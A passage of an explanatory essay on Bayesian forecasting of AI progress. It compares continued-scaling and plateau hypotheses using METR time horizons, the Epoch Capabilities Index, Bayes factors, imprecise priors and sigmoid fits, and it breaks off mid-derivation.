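# Bayesian forecasting of AI progress when the priors are disputed

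## The forecasting dispute and the Bayesian terms it uses

Bayesian forecasting of AI progress gives a probability to each of several rival hypotheses about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) and revises those probabilities when new measurements arrive. Much of the argument is about whether the capability of the leading systems will keep rising or level off. Continued scaling means that a stated measure of capability keeps rising at about its recent rate until a stated date. A plateau means that the measure has already leveled off or will do so at some unknown later date. The probability a forecaster gives each hypothesis before counting the evidence in question is called the prior, and people start from very different priors.

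The forecasters in this dispute mostly look at the same numbers. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the findings of eleven weeks' work inside the AI developer Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3. Zvi inferred from this, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. The same month Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from data on everyday work inside two companies. He calculated that AI systems there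 reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

The same data can support both readings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's coding agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. The success rate doubled in seven months, but the agents still failed more often than they succeeded.

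Some of this disagreement is about what the measurements represent, and better measurements might reduce it, but some would probably remain. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations. When data can be interpreted in several ways, people's conclusions depend a good deal on their prior beliefs, so published forecasts of when AI will match human experts differ by decades.

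### The time horizon

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon: the time humans typically take over tasks that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the AI agent (a model with tools, working by itself) six times on each task. Then it fits a logistic curve, which gives a probability of success for every task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* the horizon, the curve is

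$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β, a positive number, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is exactly one half.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent also does not have a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

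On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. (At 80% success, Naam reads the same model's horizon as about four hours.) The suite has too few long tasks, so once a model succeeds at nearly everything in it, the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% is poorly constrained, and modelling choices that used to be harmless begin to matter. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites an interval of 5 to 66 hours, wide enough that he thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

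The warning applies to the task suite METR was using in May. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Models did worse at work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest evidence is therefore against a general halt, but it is consistent with progress staying confined to work that a machine can mark.

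The growth rate depends on the start date. In January, when METR (2026) introduced the suite it was still using in May, it estimated the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. These equal yearly growth factors of about 17, 7 and 3.6. Newsroom America gives the popular version, a doubling every four months, which is a factor of 8 per year. Someone therefore has to specify which rate "the recent rate" refers to before anyone can test it as a hypothesis.

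The time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This means the pace of improvement can change while the doubling time stays constant.

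### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the other widely used measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI needs such a scale because a single benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models once they approach full marks. For each benchmark, it fits a logistic curve from a model's ECI to its expected score, so that results on easy old tests and hard new ones contribute to the same measure. An ECI value means little by itself, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives two reference points: it set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on a mathematics index meant to be comparable with the ECI.

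The latest score, 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, comes second-hand from Globaia. A year earlier, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. Comparing the two scores is risky because Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which moves old scores by a few points. GPT-4, for example, is at 122 on Globaia's chart but was at 125.8 in an earlier Epoch table. The 20-point difference is therefore uncertain evidence of an acceleration over the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the leading models since September 2024. Globaia also leaves open whether the November jump is a one-off.

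OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Models without that ability improved by only 6 points a year. OpenAI keeps an internal version of the index, which has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The recent rate seems to be between 14 and 16 points a year, setting aside the November reading until Epoch has more models near it.

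The ECI and the time horizon largely agree. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one about every 4.3 months. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent. In its April study, Epoch noted that the measures on which it found acceleration lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where developers have aimed their training and a machine can check the answer. Hong (2026) went beyond such tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, trying six models on actual Epoch work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

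### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule prescribes how much data should change a belief. *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* (Wagenmakers and Matzke, 2024) describes it in words as present knowledge equalling past knowledge multiplied by a "predictive updating factor". Hypotheses that predicted the data well become more plausible, and those that predicted it badly become less plausible. Wagenmakers and Matzke add that nobody can learn from data with only one hypothesis, because there is no other hypothesis to compare it with.

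For one hypothesis *H* and data *D* the rule is P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*), where the bar means "given". The awkward term is P(*D*), the probability of the data on any hypothesis whatever. To compute it, a forecaster needs a complete list of hypotheses, including a catch-all for the possibility that none of the named ones is true. Writing the rule out for two hypotheses and dividing one line by the other removes that term:

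$$\frac{P(H_1|D)}{P(H_2|D)} = \frac{P(D|H_1)}{P(D|H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

or, in words, posterior ratio = Bayes factor × prior ratio. The price of the simplification is that the result compares *H*₁ with *H*₂ and gives no absolute probability for either.

To illustrate the terms, suppose a gardener finds an unlabeled packet of seeds. The seeds are either fresh, in which case 90% sprout, or old, in which case 50% do. She remembers buying one fresh packet for every three old ones, so her **prior ratio** of fresh to old is 1/3. She plants ten seeds and eight sprout.

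The **likelihood** of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. For fresh seed, the probability of exactly eight sprouts in ten is 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 0.194, where 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight sprout. For old seed it is 45 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.044. Neither number is the probability that the seed is fresh or old, and the two need not add up to one. The **Bayes factor** is one likelihood divided by the other, here about 4.4 in favour of fresh. The **posterior ratio** is the Bayes factor times the prior ratio, 4.4 × 1/3, or about 1.5. If fresh and old are the only possibilities, the probability of fresh seed is now 60%, up from 25%.

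Her neighbour remembers the shopping differently, with three fresh packets for every old one. He accepts the same eight sprouts and the same factor of 4.4, so his posterior ratio is about 13, or a 93% probability that the packet is fresh. Both did the arithmetic correctly and updated by the same factor, but they still disagree because they started with different priors.

Forecasters can dispute the Bayes factor as well as the prior ratio. Suppose that nobody knows how old the old seed is, and that its sprouting rate might be 30% or 70%, each with probability one half. The likelihood of "old" is then the average of the likelihoods at those two rates, about 0.117, and the Bayes factor drops from 4.4 to about 1.6. The sprouts and the average sprouting rate for old seed are the same as before. The Bayes factor dropped because of the spread of rates assumed for old seed, which someone had to choose.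 "Plateau" also has unknowns, such as when it begins, so two forecasters who make different assumptions about them can get different Bayes factors from the same evidence.

### Wide forecasts and imprecise forecasts

A forecaster who says "I'm very uncertain about the date" may mean any of three things. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the forecaster is estimating the year in which an AI system first passes some agreed test. If no system has passed already, the chance of passing in each year from 2027 on is 10% under a fast model and 3% under a slow one. The median is the first year by the end of which the total probability reaches at least one half, which is 2033 under the fast model and 2049 under the slow one.

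**A wide distribution.** One forecaster gives each model a weight of one half. Counting 2027 as year 1, her probability that no system has passed by the end of year *n* is ½(0.9ⁿ + 0.97ⁿ), which first falls below one half in year 12, so her median is 2038. Her distribution is very wide, with a 12% chance of a pass by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance reached only in 2080. It is still precise, because it gives a single probability of a pass by any given date, such as 43% by the end of 2035.

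**She may have low confidence in the number.** Perhaps she chose the even weights in five minutes and suspects that an afternoon with a good critic would leave the weight on the fast model anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, which would put her median anywhere from 2042 to 2035. Her confidence is low in the sense that her forecast would move easily. Someone who had studied the question for years might give the same 2038 median and the same spread, yet hardly change them. She can still give a single median today, because if she assigns probabilities to the weights she might end up with, they average out to a single weight that she can use in the formula.

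**A set of priors.** Her colleague thinks he has no reason to favour any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 over another. Averaging them would require a further set of weights that he has no better grounds for choosing, so he keeps them all. A set of priors contains every prior distribution a forecaster considers admissible and is used in place of a single prior. Philosophers call it a representor. When the priors in the set give different probabilities for an event, the resulting range is called an imprecise probability. His probability of a pass by the end of 2035 ranges from 35% to 50%, and he reports medians from 2035 to 2042 instead of a single median year.

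That last range, 2035 to 2042, is the range of medians across his admissible priors. Each of those priors is spread over many decades, so the range doesn't mean that the pass will probably come between those years. On the even-weighted prior, which belongs to his set, the chance of that is about 21%. He can still use Bayes' rule, but he has to apply it to every prior in the set.

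## Turning continued scaling and plateau into testable hypotheses

Whatever priors a forecaster starts with, Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood for each hypothesis. "AI progress will hit a wall" doesn't have one because it doesn't specify which measure stops improving, at what level, or when, so nobody can calculate how probable a 12-hour time horizon would be if the claim were true. A hypothesis has a likelihood only once someone has specified the measure, its scale, its curve over time, how much individual readings scatter around that curve, and the period the claim covers.

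The scatter is easy to forget. A bare curve gives probability zero to every reading that isn't exactly on it. The usual repair is to add a random error to the logarithm of the curve:

$$\log_2 h_i = \log_2 f(t_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

*h*ᵢ is the measured horizon of model *i*, *t*ᵢ is its release date, *f* is the curve, and σ is the typical error, in doublings. In its March 2026 review of modelling choices, METR estimated that task selection alone often leaves a factor of two of uncertainty in both directions. If that is a 95% interval, σ is about half a doubling before accounting for real differences between models. One of the time-horizon work's main authors writes in a January note published by METR (2026) that many people overstate the work's precision.

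The errors are also highly correlated between models because all the models attempt the same tasks, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the paper that introduced the time horizon. An unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's position on it. For a reading such as "at least 16 hours", the likelihood is the total probability that the hypothesis assigns to horizons of 16 hours or more.

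### Three shapes of growth

Let *h*₀ be the horizon at time zero and *d* the time it takes to double. Exponential growth is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

and the logarithm of the horizon then rises in a straight line. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time itself shrinks. In a simple version each doubling takes a fraction *r* less time than the one before:

$$h(t) = h_0\left(1 - \frac{rt}{d}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-r)}$$

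The exponent is negative, so the formula goes to infinity at the finite time *d*/*r*. It can only describe a limited stretch of history. Saturating growth has a ceiling *K*, and the usual formula for it is the logistic curve, one of the S-shaped curves that people call sigmoids:

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-k(t-t^*)}}$$

The number *k* sets how steep the curve is. The date *t*\* is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and *h* is half of *K*.

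The table shows horizons in hours for an invented example. All three curves start at one hour. The exponential doubles every four months. The faster curve also takes four months to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The logistic starts at almost the same growth rate as the exponential and has a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Months | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Logistic |
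|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 29 | 14 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | about 40,000 | 72 |

After eight months the horizon has quadrupled, and a measurement with a factor-of-two error could not distinguish the curves. Long before the inflection, the exponential term in the logistic's denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is approximately the exponential *Ke*^(*k*(*t*−*t*\*)). The logistic falls short of that exponential by exactly the fraction *h*/*K*, so it is 5% lower at 5% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. With a four-month doubling time, the logistic takes about 17 months to rise from 5% to 50% of the ceiling.

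Kwa and colleagues use this to explain why they did not fit a logistic curve to METR's horizons. Without signs of levelling off, they write, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They had only 12 frontier models, and a two-parameter exponential already accounted for at least 96% of the variance, so they expected a curve with more parameters to fit noise. Their statistical reasoning seems right to me, but a logistic curve in its early stretch would have fitted just as well, so the good exponential fit is not evidence against a coming plateau.

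Epoch AI's April study fitted eight curves to each of four measures and ranked them mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. On three measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. But none of the eight curves has a ceiling. Six can only run straight or bend upwards, and the two with broken lines can at most change slope. The study is therefore evidence about whether progress sped up, but it didn't test whether progress is levelling off towards a ceiling.

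### The sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each the best of its day, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They chose the curve with the smallest mean squared error in minutes. Its inflection fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication, and they concluded that a plateau in the near future was at least plausible. They also presented the result as contradicting METR, which they said had claimed that a logistic fit puts the inflection far in the future. They cite an appendix to an earlier version of METR's paper for this. The current version makes the weaker claim that nobody can predict the date of the inflection.

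Measuring the error in minutes assumes that every reading has the same normally distributed error, whether the horizon is two seconds or two hours. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so a curve that gave it a horizon of zero would add only about a thousandth of a square minute to the total squared error. On a logarithmic scale, the error would be infinite. The few models with horizons above half an hour therefore almost entirely determine the fit, and the years of earlier growth that make METR's trend look exponential have little effect.

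Ge and colleagues know that a curve alone can't settle the matter, so they add a mechanism. Their other model multiplies the capability of the base model, which comes from scaling up data and model size, by a contribution from reasoning training:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,[1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)]$$

The functions *b* and *r* describe how base and reasoning capability grow with release date, and *r* drops out for models without reasoning. Ge and colleagues tried sigmoids, exponentials and flexible splines for both, and fitted each version to the models' successes and failures on METR's tasks. The mean squared error, in minutes, was 204 for the sigmoid version, 512 for splines and 2,875 for exponentials, compared with 340 for METR's own exponential and 27 for the simple logistic. In the sigmoid version, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning capability was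 projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of evenly spaced sigmoids. Such a product grows exponentially until the first component passes its inflection. Growth then slows as one component after another matures, and after the last inflection the product stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum. A long run of rapid growth can therefore come from a series of technologies that each level off. They acknowledge that their model assumes progress will plateau without a new breakthrough, so the data only help to estimate when the plateau comes.

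They acknowledge several limitations. They tested every fit on the same data they used to make it, and their models have more parameters than METR's exponential. They call the comparison of errors unfair because METR minimised errors in the logarithm, while they scored everything in minutes. They have not validated their assumption that the components multiply, and they include only base models and reasoning. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still say in the abstract that they are not offering a rigorous forecast.

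### The fitted ceiling and the later readings

The paper gives no figure for the ceiling of the simple logistic, but we can estimate it roughly. The curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. METR's horizons for the models around that date were about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, from August, which suggests a ceiling of around four hours. The mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models also limits how high the ceiling could be. With that error, no model can be more than about 20 minutes off the curve, so the curve was below about 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out. It had already passed half its ceiling by then, so the ceiling can hardly be more than twice that, or about five and a quarter hours.

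In March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, more than twice the highest possible ceiling. That estimate is uncertain. It falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has published, and other reasonable success curves lower it by up to 35%. METR also could not rule out that correcting errors in the task lengths would cut the longest horizons by 60%, which would bring Opus 4.6 under five hours. The May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is harder to explain away, because cutting its lower bound of 16 hours by 60% still leaves more than six hours.

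The comparison also involves two different test suites. Ge and colleagues used horizons from a suite of 170 tasks, and the 2026 measurements come from one of about 230. Even on the generous assumption that the newer suite doubled every horizon, the ceiling would be at most ten and a half hours, which Mythos Preview still exceeds. The fitted ceiling was therefore too low, although the Opus measurement alone would not establish this.

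*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to Ge and colleagues, whom it calls the Wharton team. It points out that the next model released did not follow their curve. The essay compares this with United Nations projections of falling birth rates and official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly predicted a levelling-off that did not come on time. It accepts that every exponential ends eventually, and objects only to the idea that the end comes just when somebody is analysing the data. The examples are all failures, so they show that such forecasts can be premature but not how often they are.

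The old exponential also forecast poorly. With a doubling every seven months, GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025 would have grown to about four and a half hours by March 2026, far below METR's figure of 12 hours. The spring readings do not distinguish METR's exponential from the two-component model, because the two forecasts do not diverge until July. The growth METR reported in November is evidence against a plateau that began in the summer, though it covers only a few months.

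Someone could now refit the logistic to the longer series and get a higher ceiling and a later inflection. If the ceiling is free to move, some logistic will fit any record of growth. A plateau hypothesis becomes testable when its proponent states beforehand how likely different ceilings or dates are.

### Slowing down depends on the scale

The inflection of June 2025 exists only on a scale of minutes. For any logistic curve the growth rate of the logarithm is

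$$\frac{d \ln h}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{h}{K}\right)$$

which falls from the very beginning. On a logarithmic chart the same curve bends downwards all along and has no inflection at all, so the date cannot mark the moment when progress began to run out.

Steady gains cause a similar confusion. A horizon that grew by two hours every three months would form a straight line when plotted in hours, but its doublings would slow drastically. Going from two hours to four would take three months, from four to eight would take six, and from eight to sixteen would take a year. Ge and colleagues conclude that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear", but these are very different futures, because a linear horizon eventually passes every level.

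Even the logarithmic scale has no special claim to be the right one. Because difficulty for AIs barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found, a developer whose models improved by equal steps of ability would see the horizon shoot through that stretch and then apparently slow down beyond it. (Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth of the horizon itself.)

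Changing the scale can change whether a measure appears to rise at a constant rate, but not whether it has stopped rising, as long as the new scale keeps the models in the same order. The plateau hypothesis should therefore be that the measure stops rising, and the hypothesis of continued scaling should specify both the rate and the scale on which it is constant.

### Full marks on a test

Scores can also flatten because the test has too few hard questions. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every year and its score follows the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmarks. If the model starts two units below the difficulty of the test, its yearly scores are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from a peak of 23 points to three, even though ability keeps rising at the same rate.

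Although the time horizon has no maximum, the task suite that METR used in March contained no task longer than 30 hours, and readings near the suite's upper end can fall when a model performs better. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The perfect record on short tasks made the fitted curve drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A few flat readings in that region are therefore not enough to infer a plateau.

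A plateau well below the maximum score is more interesting. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied thousands of models, most with open weights. At each level of pretraining compute, it estimated a boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, the boundary fitted to older models held for newer ones to within two percentage points. On difficult mathematics, it kept rising. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the boundary was 42% on the science test GPQA and 54% on the mathematics test, so both were well below the maximum score.

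A stable boundary of this kind means that newer training methods got no more out of the same computing power. Scores can still rise over time if developers use more of it, so a forecaster has to say whether a plateau claim is about progress per year or per unit of computing power.

A good likelihood accounts for the limits of the test. Scores that flatten at 98% are about equally probable whether ability is rising or not, so they should not change anyone's forecast. Scores that flatten at 50%, and stay flat on a harder replacement test, are much more probable under a plateau than under continued scaling.

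### Whether a new technique counts

In Epoch AI's comparison, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, on top of a one-off jump when they arrived. People disagree about whose forecast this supports. Ge and colleagues think that base models had levelled off because further scaling cost too much, and that reasoning training happened to take over. On that view, anyone who extends METR's trend is assuming more breakthroughs of the same size. One could reply that the trend has always depended on finding new techniques.

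The airspeed record, which *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses as an example, gives some support to both hypotheses. The record kept climbing as turbojets and later engines replaced propellers, although each technology reached its own limit. Then it stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor to the ramjet. Zhang and colleagues similarly allow that a new kind of training could raise what models achieve with the same computing power.

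The boundary between scaling and a new technique is unclear. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months of each other, developers began giving models more computing power while they answered, making heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and having models write out their reasoning. More computing power seems like scaling and written reasoning like a new technique, but the data do not separate their effects.

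Forecasters can choose whether new techniques count towards the trend, as long as they decide before seeing the results. "The trend continues by whatever means" and "the trend continues with present methods" are different hypotheses and need different likelihoods. Someone who predicted in 2023 that larger base models would sustain the trend cannot count reasoning models as a success, and someone who predicted that capability as a whole would stall cannot later claim to have meant only base models. Anyone who counts new techniques also has to accept being wrong if none arrives to sustain the trend.

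### Definitions of C, P0 and P1

These definitions use round numbers for illustration. The measure is METR's 50% time horizon for the best available model, regardless of technique, on a logarithmic scale. The period runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028. Time *t* is in months from the start, and *h*₀ is the true horizon on the first day.

- **C, continued scaling:** the horizon doubles every four months throughout the period, so *h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*t*/4).
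- **P0, a plateau that has already begun:** the horizon stays where it is, so *h*(*t*) = *h*₀.
- **P1, a plateau that begins later:** the horizon follows C until an unknown month *T* and then stays level, so *h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(min(*t*, *T*)/4). Every *T* from 0 to 24 is equally likely.

A doubling time of four months falls between METR's estimates for models since 2024 and for models since 2023. Readings scatter around each curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so about 95% of them fall within a factor of two of the curve. A forecaster can test the same hypotheses on past data by moving the start date back and using the rate known at the time.

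Under C, the horizon grows eightfold in the first year and 64-fold over two years. Starting from 16 hours, it would reach 128 hours after one year and 1,024 after two, which is roughly half a year of full-time work. METR would need tasks of that length to measure it. If its longest tasks are shorter than the horizon, the measurement is only a lower bound, and the likelihood has to treat it as one.

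The choice of an even spread over *T* affects the Bayes factor. Until month *T*, P1 and C make identical predictions, so growth on trend can rule out only the versions of P1 in which the plateau should already have started.

The three hypotheses are mutually exclusive but do not cover every possible outcome. A horizon that doubles once a year fits none of them, and neither does faster-than-exponential growth, whose prior is disputed separately. Both belong to the catch-all. C covers only the period through 2028, so it is compatible with a plateau that begins in 2029.

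## How strongly the data separates the hypotheses

Under continued scaling (C), the time horizon doubles once in the first four months of 2027. Under a plateau that has already begun (P0), it does not change. Suppose METR then tests a new model and measures a horizon *x* doublings above the starting level. The measurement error mostly determines how much a forecaster should update on this result. The calculations below for C, P0 and P1 use assumed numbers for illustration.

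### Continued scaling against a plateau now

If the error is normal with a standard deviation of σ doublings, the two likelihoods are

$$L_C = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad L_{P0} = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Dividing the first by the second cancels the factor in front. The exponents combine through *x*² − (*x* − 1)² = 2*x* − 1, so the Bayes factor for C against P0 is

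$$\frac{L_C}{L_{P0}} = \exp\left(\frac{2x-1}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the reading shows exactly one doubling, this factor is exp(1/(2σ²)). The definitions of C, P0 and P1 set the error σ at half a doubling, so the factor is *e*², or about 7.4. The second column of factors uses the larger error that METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview suggests.

| Observed growth, in doublings | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.69 |
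|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 in favour of P0 | 2.9 in favour of P0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 in favour of C | 2.9 in favour of C |
| 1.5 | 55 in favour of C | 8.2 in favour of C |

The factor keeps rising when growth overshoots the trend, because although C fits a reading of 1.5 doublings less well than a reading of one, P0 fits it much worse. Even if C is true, a single reading will be closer to P0's prediction about 16% of the time at σ = 0.5 and about 23% at σ = 0.69.

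Waiting helps a lot, because the exponent in the likelihood ratio grows with the square of the predicted gap. After a year C predicts three doublings, and a reading exactly on trend gives a ratio of exp(9/(2σ²)), which is about 13,000 at σ = 0.69 and 66 million at σ = 0.5. The second figure is not credible, because it relies on the normal curve being right six standard deviations out, where a broken test or a contaminated task is a far more likely explanation than chance. If there is a 1% chance that a reading is worthless and equally likely to lie anywhere in a span of ten doublings, the 66 million falls to about 800, which is still ample evidence against P0.

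### How large the error is

METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a span of 2.7 doublings. A normal 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so σ is about 0.69 doublings. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a σ of 0.93 doublings and a Bayes factor of only 1.8 between hypotheses whose predictions differ by one doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guessed than those of shorter tasks.

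Most of the width of both intervals, though, lies above the estimate, because the suite has too few hard tasks to rule out a much longer horizon. The lower side matters more for judging whether the horizon has risen at all. For Mythos Preview, the distance from 16 hours down to 8.5 implies a σ of about 0.47, so 0.5 and 0.69 are both defensible.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the starting level exactly, but METR has to measure that too. If the two readings have independent errors, the variance of their difference is 2σ², and one observed doubling yields a likelihood ratio of only 2.7 at σ = 0.5 and 1.7 at σ = 0.69. Errors that the two readings share cancel out of the difference, so if half of the error variance is shared, the ratios are again 7.4 and 2.9.

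The evidence suggests that much of the error is shared. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the error grows with the horizon.

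When METR replaced its first task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These shifts range from 0.15 to 1.2 doublings. Because the estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who compares estimates from before and after such a change should therefore assume a larger σ than one who compares estimates from a single suite.

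Repeated runs of the same model on the same tasks provide less evidence than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Multiplying the probabilities of all runs as if they were independent therefore counts much of the same evidence several times.

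The readings from early 2026 give a rough real example. Lee describes Opus 4.6's 12 hours as twice the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which puts GPT-5.2 at about six hours. About four months later, Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, 1.4 doublings above GPT-5.2. With σ = 0.69, this favours continued scaling over a plateau that began in December by a factor of about 6.8, or 2.6 if the errors in the two readings were independent. A plateau in December 2025 looked doubtful by May but was still possible on these two readings alone.

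The same readings were much weaker evidence about the rate of growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether Mythos was a fluke and noted that one point hardly changes the best estimate of the trend. He said he would watch for an 80% horizon of six hours, which would mean six months of progress in two months. Naam's later reading of about four hours fell short of that.

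A test without hard enough tasks limits the Bayes factor, however much the models improve. Suppose the suite cannot measure anything above the starting level, so METR can only report "at least *h*₀". Under P0, that report has a probability of one half, since the error is as likely to be positive as negative. Under C, its probability is 98% after one doubling and nearly 100% after ten, so the Bayes factor can never exceed 2. The much longer tasks METR added in November therefore matter more for this comparison than testing another model on the old suite would.

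### Continued scaling against a later plateau

P1 made every month of 2027 and 2028 equally likely as the start of the plateau, so the plateau was certain to start by the end of 2028. Many people who expect a plateau have no such deadline in mind. Their view is better described by a constant hazard of *h* per year, which means that a plateau that has not yet started always has the same chance of starting in the next month. (Here *h* by itself is the hazard, not the horizon.) The probability that the plateau has not started after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). With *h* = 0.3, a plateau has a 26% chance of starting in the first year, and the average wait is a little over three years.

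Let *L*_*C* be the likelihood of the data under C, and *L*_*s* their likelihood if the plateau began at time *s*. The likelihood under P1 is an average over the possible starting dates:

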